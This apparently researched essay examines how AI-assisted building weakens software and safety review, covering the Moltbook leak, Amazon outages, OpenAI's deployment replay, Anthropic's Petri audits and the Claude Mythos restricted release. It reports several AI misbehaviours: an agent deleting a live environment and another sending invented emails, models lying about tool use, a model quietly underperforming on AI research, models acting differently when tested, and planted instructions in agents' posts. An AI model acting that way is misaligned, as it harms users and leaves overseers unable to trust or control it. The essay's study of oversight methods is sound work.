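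Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors would and found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change its entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held login credentials for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some containing keys to people's OpenAI accounts. The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned all those agents.

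An intruder with an agent's credentials could post in its name. Jameson O'Reilly, who found the flaw independently, described a worse danger in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, which was that the intruder could plant instructions in the agent's past posts that it might obey when it next read them. Many of these agents had access to their owners' private data, so the damage could have spread well beyond Moltbook.

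At least one person seems to have used the flaw. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a human using an agent's credentials made the site's most alarming post, in which an agent appeared to propose a secret language that humans could not read.

Moltbook fixed the flaws within three hours of Wiz's report, but it needed four rounds of repairs. Visitors could still edit other people's posts after the first two rounds, and could still read nearly 30,000 email addresses after the third. Each time, the outside researchers found what the repair had missed. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that when he contacted Schlicht about the flaws, Schlicht said he would have AI try to fix them.

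O'Reilly also doubted that Schlicht would replace the agents' credentials, because this would lock the agents out. The Next Web later reported that he did. But he could not replace the OpenAI keys, which belonged to accounts with another company, or make the email addresses private again.

The fault was a single database setting that an expert could have found in minutes. Schlicht skipped review because he had no colleague, investor or client who would have asked for it, not because it was slow or expensive. Before coding agents, he would probably have had to drop the idea or hire a developer, who might have checked the setting. Professional teams can miss such faults too, and Wiz had previously found a similar leak at the AI company DeepSeek.

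The trial did not reveal the leak, because the leak did not slow the site's growth. Schlicht knew about a different danger, that an agent that had helped with its owner's tax return might post the owner's income. He planned to check posts before they appeared but had not yet built the filter, according to TBPN Digest.

The ease of building with AI explains this case much better than competition does, since there is no sign that Schlicht was racing a rival. AI allowed one person to release a product that might otherwise never have existed. No one had the job of reviewing it, so there was no safety review for AI to remove.

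### Amazon's outages and its denial

On March 5, 2026, shoppers on Amazon could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 6.3 million lost orders that day and 120,000 in a smaller outage three days earlier. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in a week.

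Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on March 10. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each one did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that the note also mentioned new uses of AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

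Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also called the reports of a new approval rule false and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

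The note and Amazon's denial were partly about different things. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the denial covers about a week. The note also referred to AI-assisted changes, which include changes an engineer makes on an AI tool's bad advice, even if no AI wrote any code.

The accounts contradict each other, however, on the approval rule. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the Financial Times story that senior engineers must sign off and Amazon's denial. According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or may have realised that the reference was wrong.

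There is more agreement that Amazon slowed down some changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shopping site, told staff that temporary measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes, get extra approvals and pass automated reliability checks. The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial if its rules covered all changes to those systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

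Amazon had also tightened its checks after an earlier incident at its cloud business, AWS. According to PC Gamer, the Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an AI coding agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied in a blog post, quoted by GeekWire, that the disruption affected one service in one region and that a person had caused it by setting access permissions incorrectly, a mistake that could have happened with any tool. According to its own account of the incident, Amazon still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

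Both explanations for the December incident could be true. The permissions allowed the agent to delete a working system, and a person with the same permissions might have hesitated before doing so.

### Does AI coding lead to more failures?

Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it supplied no data, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Studies of other companies mostly suggest that incidents are more common with AI tools, though none of the studies below assigned the tools at random.

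The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys software teams every year. It measures instability by how often a release needs immediate repair and how many releases are unplanned fixes for bugs that affect users. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (the speed and volume of releases). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that throughput now rose with AI adoption, but so did instability.

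DORA compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, but its survey covers a single point in time and relies on what people report about their own teams. Its measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI and trust it with how readily they turn to it. The survey therefore can't show whether AI-written code fails more often than code written by people.

If a company makes more changes and a larger share of them fail, the two increases multiply. 7ynk3r (2026) notes in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* that a later DORA report on the financial return from AI assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 fail. Demirer and colleagues found that releases on GitHub increased by 30%. If the company's changes increase by the same amount and 6% of them fail, it will have 78 failures a month, which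 is 56% more, although each change is only slightly more likely to fail.

The Faros AI data that Osmani cites on slower code reviews comes from companies' own software systems rather than a survey. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that bugs per developer also rose by 54% and incidents per code change by 242.7%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents that 7ynk3r cites alongside it. If both described the same totals, the number of changes would have had to fall by more than half, but Faros says that output went up. The figures may be averages across teams of very different sizes, in which case the typical change would not necessarily have become three times as likely to cause an incident.

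CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) also found that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix, although a small minority of teams increased their output and stayed stable. The company, which runs automated tests and releases for software teams, analyzed 28.7 million runs from September 2025. Many failed runs are good for users because a test stopped a fault before release.

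More failures are therefore likely but not inevitable. Google Cloud attributes the problem to teams that make more changes without strong automated testing, good version control and quick feedback. DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, because companies are always under pressure to move faster.

People still take part in most changes at the leading companies, at least formally. By 2026, AI generated 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But steering doesn't necessarily include review, because someone can tell an agent what to build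 without reading the result.

Even people who review code may not read it carefully. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that some colleagues rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" at Google, where developers who get a constant stream of small requests start to click "Approve" by reflex. If Amazon did require senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change, it could have created the same problem.

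### When rollback can replace review

Software companies can reasonably skip some reviews because they can easily undo many mistakes. Version control records every change to the code, so engineers can return to an earlier version. A staged rollout limits how many people receive a faulty change. With automatic rollback, monitoring software restores the old version when it detects a problem, such as a jump in errors or a drop in sales.

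The reported losses at Amazon show roughly how much this can save. If the 6.3 million lost orders were spread evenly over six hours, a fault that reached only 1% of shoppers and lasted ten minutes would have lost about 1,750. Suppose one change in 10,000 has such a fault and reviewers catch half of them. Reviewing a change would then save 315 orders on average without these protections, but only about one order for every 11 changes reviewed with them. A company with these protections could sensibly stop reviewing most changes for this kind of fault.

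Experience also supports quick, reversible releases. In DORA's foreword, Gene Kim, who worked on the research that led to the group, recalls that companies once planned and approved releases so laboriously that they dared to make them only once a year, and the releases still caused chaos. By 2013, teams seemed to become more reliable by releasing smaller changes much more often.

But many teams are slow to recover. In the 2025 survey, only 21% of respondents said their organisation usually restored service within an hour of a bad release. Another 35% said it took less than a day, and about 15% said it took more than a week. At Amazon's scale, a checkout failure that affected 1% of shoppers for a day would lose about 250,000 orders.

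DORA also found that instability was just as harmful to products, and to the people working on them, where AI use was high. It tested the argument that instability matters less when AI lets teams repair faults quickly, and found no evidence for it.

Rollback restores the code but not necessarily anything else:

| Fault | What the company can restore | What it may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout stops working | The previous version of the code | Orders lost in the meantime |
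| New code writes wrong details into customers' records | The old code, and old records from a backup | Genuine changes made since the backup |
| An agent deletes a live database | The data in the last backup | Anything newer |
| Login credentials leak | Control of the accounts, by issuing new credentials | Whatever an intruder has already copied or done |
| Private messages leak | Access limits, to prevent further copying | The privacy of those messages |

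Automatic rollback also works only if the fault shows up in the figures the company monitors. A broken checkout will show up there, but a data leak may not. If Schlicht had released Moltbook to 1% of its users first, fewer people's details would have been at risk, but the site would still have looked like a success.

Boonstra gives an example from inside Google. An AI agent that had been asked to create a button also clicked it, which connected the agent to an old email program with no safeguards. Fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content, which could not be unsent by deleting the button. Boonstra's team then required a permission check before an agent could use any tool, and replaced real names and addresses in its templates with placeholders.

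Those permission checks, like Amazon's peer review for access to live systems, come just before a step that may be impossible to undo. This uses reviewers' time better than sorting changes by size, since the fault at Moltbook was a single setting. A company could rely on rollback for most changes to layout or search ranking, and reserve human review for changes that affect who can see personal data, delete records or send messages to outsiders.

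### A lone builder and a company that pays for its outages

Amazon loses sales whenever its checkout fails, so it has a strong reason to prevent failures. It reportedly slowed changes to its ordering and payment systems within days of the March outages, even though it was still encouraging engineers to use AI. Schlicht had much less to lose, because most of the danger fell on people whose credentials, messages and email addresses were in the database.

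Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, after the leak, and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, The Next Web reported. Neither side disclosed the price, and Meta may have wanted the idea or the people more than the software. But other builders could reasonably conclude that a fast launch can pay off even if it exposes users' private data.

Amazon's incentives have gaps too. An outage costs it sales immediately, but a leak that did not interrupt shopping would cost it nothing until someone discovered it. The independent merchants who sell through its site also lose orders in an outage, but have no say in how Amazon tests its code. Amazon had also recently cut about 30,000 corporate jobs. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, pointed out that mandatory peer review needs the kind of people Amazon had been laying off.

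Wiz proposes building some of the checks into the tools that lone builders use. AI coding assistants could restrict access to new databases by default, and hosting services could scan finished apps for unsafe settings before they go live. Such a scan might have caught Moltbook's fault even if Schlicht did not know such a fault was possible.

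## Cheaper review: replayed conversations and automated audits

Wiz's proposed scan for unsafe settings would run without a reviewer, and AI developers are also automating harder kinds of review. Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) becomes more important "to let safety research keep pace". If AI lowers the cost of review as well as the cost of building, companies may have less reason to replace review with trials.

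Cheaper review can help even if it still costs more than a trial. In the earlier example, the maker replaced a review that cost 0.6 and caught 90% of harmful features with a trial that cost nothing and caught half. If AI cut the cost of the review to 0.3, the maker would do both. Assuming the two catch harmful features independently, together they would catch 95%, and the average result for society would rise from −0.5 to about 7.8, not counting any harm during the trial.

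### Replaying old conversations

Since late 2025 OpenAI researchers have been testing new models on conversations that people have already had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
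2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use AI to search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for known kinds, such as hateful content. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

No user sees the replies from step 2, so a dangerous one harms nobody.

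The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. For a fault that appears in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse:

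| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, even though the rate had tripled. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as forecast. Emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its standard tests after the trouble with GPT-4o, was forecast to fall slightly but became two and a half times as common.

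Williams and colleagues trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove most of the worst errors.

They also compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a fixed set of prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content from either model. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

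Replay had less of an advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It did better than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, and a preregistered statistical test found no overall advantage. Replay did do better in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these larger changes, but it can't tell beforehand where they will occur.

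The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also came too late to affect its launch. The team registered a first set before the release, but replaced it about six weeks later after improving the system. Nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, so the test was still fair, but it did not fully reproduce the conditions of a launch decision.

The search for unfamiliar faults has one retrospective success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later replayed conversations with that model, they found that the automated search would have exposed the problem before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. It was also fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would detect rarer faults.

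OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. The company can lower the limit by replaying more conversations, which takes more computing time but, unlike a larger trial, exposes nobody to the faults. For the rarest faults, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a more efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt, but someone still has to supply the prompt.

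### Models that play the user

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests a model without needing past conversations. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a user in a manic episode who wants praise for a grand plan. One model, the auditor, invents the details, plays the user and fakes the results of any software the tested model tries to use. If a line of conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model, the judge, reads the whole exchange and scores it for faults such as deception and sycophancy. People can then read the worst conversations.

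Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models in 111 situations. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. By January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had 181 situations. For each model, two auditors each ran all 181, and three judges each scored the 362 resulting conversations, giving 1,086 sets of scores. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, and explained that it wanted outsiders to see the results as neutral.

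*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, and compares the tool's judge models with people who scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75. With so few conversations, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.92, and the team had refined its instructions using mistakes made by these two models. Opus agreed with people most on very good and very bad conversations, which matter most if a company only wants to know whether a fault is present.

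The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. Gupta and colleagues deliberately gave models odd habits, then tried to detect them. For one habit, an increasingly peppy tone, the altered model and a normal one differed by about six points on a ten-point scale with most auditors, but by only one point with GPT-5 as the auditor. A company could therefore get a reassuring result because its auditor was bad at provoking the fault.

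OpenAI researchers have tested Petri's rankings independently. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and asked GPT-5.4 to look for any bad behaviour. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, even though one used everyday chats and the other used invented emergencies. Both methods may be picking up a general tendency to behave well. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failings, such as making things up, and be less informative about the rare, serious dangers Petri was built to find.

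### What an automated review costs

A full Petri audit usually takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Gupta and colleagues needed a few days to design and run tests of four behaviours on 16 models. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using its Mythos Preview model more widely as an agent within the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI has to set up replay only once and can then reuse the conversations and graders.

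An automated audit can be as fast as a trial, because users' feedback takes time too. This weakens one of the main commercial arguments for testing on users.

Most of the saving comes from using models for grading. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate for AI voice agents. Having three people score each of 100 five-minute calls would take about 35 hours of work a week, while two models could score the same calls for a few dollars. Under the plan, people would still assign the two most disputed scores and spot-check a tenth of the rest.

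Those human checks can cancel the saving if the judge is poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares the cost of two ways to estimate the share of faulty replies, θ, to a given precision. A company can have people grade a random sample, or it can have a model grade M replies and people check the model's grades on B of them. With the model, the variance of the estimate is A/B + D/M. A is the part that shrinks as people check more grades, and it is larger when the judge is less reliable. D is the part that shrinks as the model grades more replies. If a model's grade costs a fraction r of a person's, using the model is cheaper when

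(√A + √(rD))² < θ(1 − θ)

Suppose 2% of replies are faulty, so the right-hand side is 0.0196, and a model's grade costs a thousandth as much as a person's. If D is 0.02, a good judge with A at 0.005 cuts the total cost by 71%, while a bad judge with A at 0.03 raises it by 61%.

OpenAI is still trying to make grading cheaper. It says its later method, LASER, selects the data most worth reviewing with a reasoning model.

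### What still takes people

Someone has to think of a fault before a model can grade conversations for it. When Anthropic's team works on situations for Petri, it spends most of that time thinking of what might go wrong. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and automated grading would have caught the flattery only if someone had thought to check for it or an open-ended search had found it.

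Running more audits doesn't solve the problem. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits on each of several versions of a model, which would have been a huge job for people. But the audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be similar, so the paper warns against treating them as 1,500 independent results.

Replay also needs conversations that resemble what people will do with the new product. An established company like OpenAI has plenty, but a start-up with a new kind of product has none, and even OpenAI can't replay requests that people will make only once a model can do more. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, forecasts based on WildChat were typically within a factor of three of the real rates for recent models, even though the conversations were two or three years old. But for the six faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as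 lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had the original code and records of past results, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. A small company would struggle to assemble such records.

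Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, though replay reduces this problem because its conversations look real.

Both methods grade what a model writes but don't measure how it affects the reader. OpenAI's replays stop after one new reply, although some people in the Times investigation were drawn in over weeks. A model can count replies that encourage dependence, but finding out how many people become dependent requires a study of actual users. Neither method would have found Moltbook's exposed database, since the fault had nothing to do with what a model wrote.

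People also have to decide when a result is too bad to accept. Judges are more consistent than they are accurate, so Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to compare scores between runs rather than rely on individual scores. An audit can therefore show that a new model is worse than the last one more reliably than it can show that either is safe. Even a comparison can be hard to act on. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. The model was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse but less likely to ignore explicit limits, so someone still had to weigh one fault against the other.

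Outside review is also still slow. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, both the report and the review went through several revisions.

Meta lets an AI system approve many launches, but replay and Petri only supply evidence and give no one the power to stop a release. OpenAI says replay has already informed some of its launch decisions, but concedes that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted rise in misbehaviour is real. A manager who wants to launch could use that doubt to dismiss an unfavourable forecast, much as OpenAI set aside its testers' unease in April 2025. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts along with the rates observed after release. If a company published its forecasts before every launch and the observed rates afterwards, outsiders could see which warnings it had overruled and how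 often those warnings had been right.

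## Release to a few first: Claude Mythos Preview and the rules for real-world tests

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, although the model was finished and many customers would have paid for it. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them that the company offered it only to organisations that could use it to repair important systems. No American law required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the decision counts against the hypothesis that developers now try products on live users instead of reviewing them first.

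### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven main partners in the restricted release, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

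Anthropic said defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon have equally capable models. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Unlike a company running an A/B test, Anthropic chose users who had a lot to gain from the model and little reason to misuse it. The main danger was to people outside that group, if the model or its findings reached attackers.

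### How dangerous it was

The restriction was worthwhile only if the model was as capable as Anthropic said. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking ability into a single index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal based on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

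Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But partners had a great deal of free usage for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of usage. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

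The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. The evidence is therefore strongest for exploits, which are what an attacker needs, and this supports Anthropic's caution even if the company overstated the model's ability to find flaws.

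### More flaws than people could fix

Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. But Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic noted that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably missed some fixes.

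The backlog was still there in November. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
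| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched it, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes, with 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares this with the 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September but only 15 fixes.

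Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that both counts leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The omission could be large, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project.

Companies also repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. Business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects usually depend on volunteers to deal with the flaws Anthropic's models find.

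In October Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and looked at 34. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and was still undecided on nine, so he had rejected about three-quarters of those he had ruled on. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, each mistaken report takes up a maintainer's time and has very little effect on Anthropic.

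A report of a flaw protects people only if someone acts on it. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck suggests that the danger was exaggerated, but this is weak evidence because the number would also be low if the programme were working. Defenders found these flaws first, and Anthropic generally withholds the details while maintainers work on a fix.

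### From restricted to general release

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now "robust enough".

The main change was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic says that when someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

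Anthropic could learn little about these safeguards from the partners, because vetted defenders don't behave like criminals. The company instead paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of trying, they found no "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. In April Anthropic had also planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first, where a failure would do less damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, even though this would block some legitimate work.

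Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so it may really have finished them in that last week. But the company judged its own work, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved or the standard dropped.

The release also brought surprises. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 deliberately gave worse help with some AI research without telling users, and that Anthropic changed this after users objected. More seriously, researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

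On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

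Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic could withdraw the model so quickly because it ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

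### Commercial reasons to hold back

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. In a draft blog post published by accident and quoted by The Information, the company wrote that Mythos was "very expensive" to run and had to become "much more efficient before any general release". *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by May some sceptics suspected Anthropic simply lacked the computers to serve everyone. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

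The prices fit the sceptics' account. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Even in June, Anthropic intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had more capacity.

The restriction was also good publicity. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls it "a fantastic PR move" and disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, though it considers the company's actions understandable.

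A shortage of computers can explain why Anthropic didn't sell the model to everyone, but not why it gave away up to $100 million of use and chose recipients who maintain critical software. Safety probably influenced the decision. But caution cost Anthropic less in April than it would have cost a company ready to serve the whole market, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety and revenue clearly conflicted.

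The Mythos case is also a limited counterexample, because the model was very expensive and had obvious dangers. Anthropic might have reviewed it carefully even while releasing minor updates with little review.

### What EU law requires before a test

The European Union's AI Act does require approval for some trials, though it would not have required it for Glasswing. Articles 60 and 61 cover high-risk systems in areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people's credit. A company may test such a system on people in real conditions before putting it on the market, but only if it follows certain rules:

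1. It must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, place, duration and participants, and how it will monitor the test.
2. The national market surveillance authority must approve the test and the plan. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat them as approved, unless national law rules this out.
3. The test may last no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
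4. Participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
5. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and may ask the company to delete their personal data.
6. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

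Unlike the Common Rule, these articles apply based on what the product does, regardless of who pays for the test or whether anyone calls it research. But the list of high-risk uses is short, so a company would not normally need approval to reorder a news feed or make a chatbot friendlier.

The 30-day rule stops a slow authority from holding up tests indefinitely. Where national law allows, it also means that an authority with too many plans to read will approve some by default, and this will happen more often if AI lets companies propose many more tests.

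The authority approves the test, but it usually doesn't decide on the release. For most systems on the list, the company itself assesses whether the product meets the Act's requirements. After launch, the company needs a new assessment only for a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance, so most small updates would not require one.

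### Sandboxes and the new dates

The Act also requires each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A public authority agrees on a plan with a company and supervises its work for a limited time before release, whereas Ng's sandbox is a company's own policy. The plan can include tests on real people. The authority can stop the work if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

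At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Those who later assess the product must take the report into account, but it isn't permission to launch. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out.

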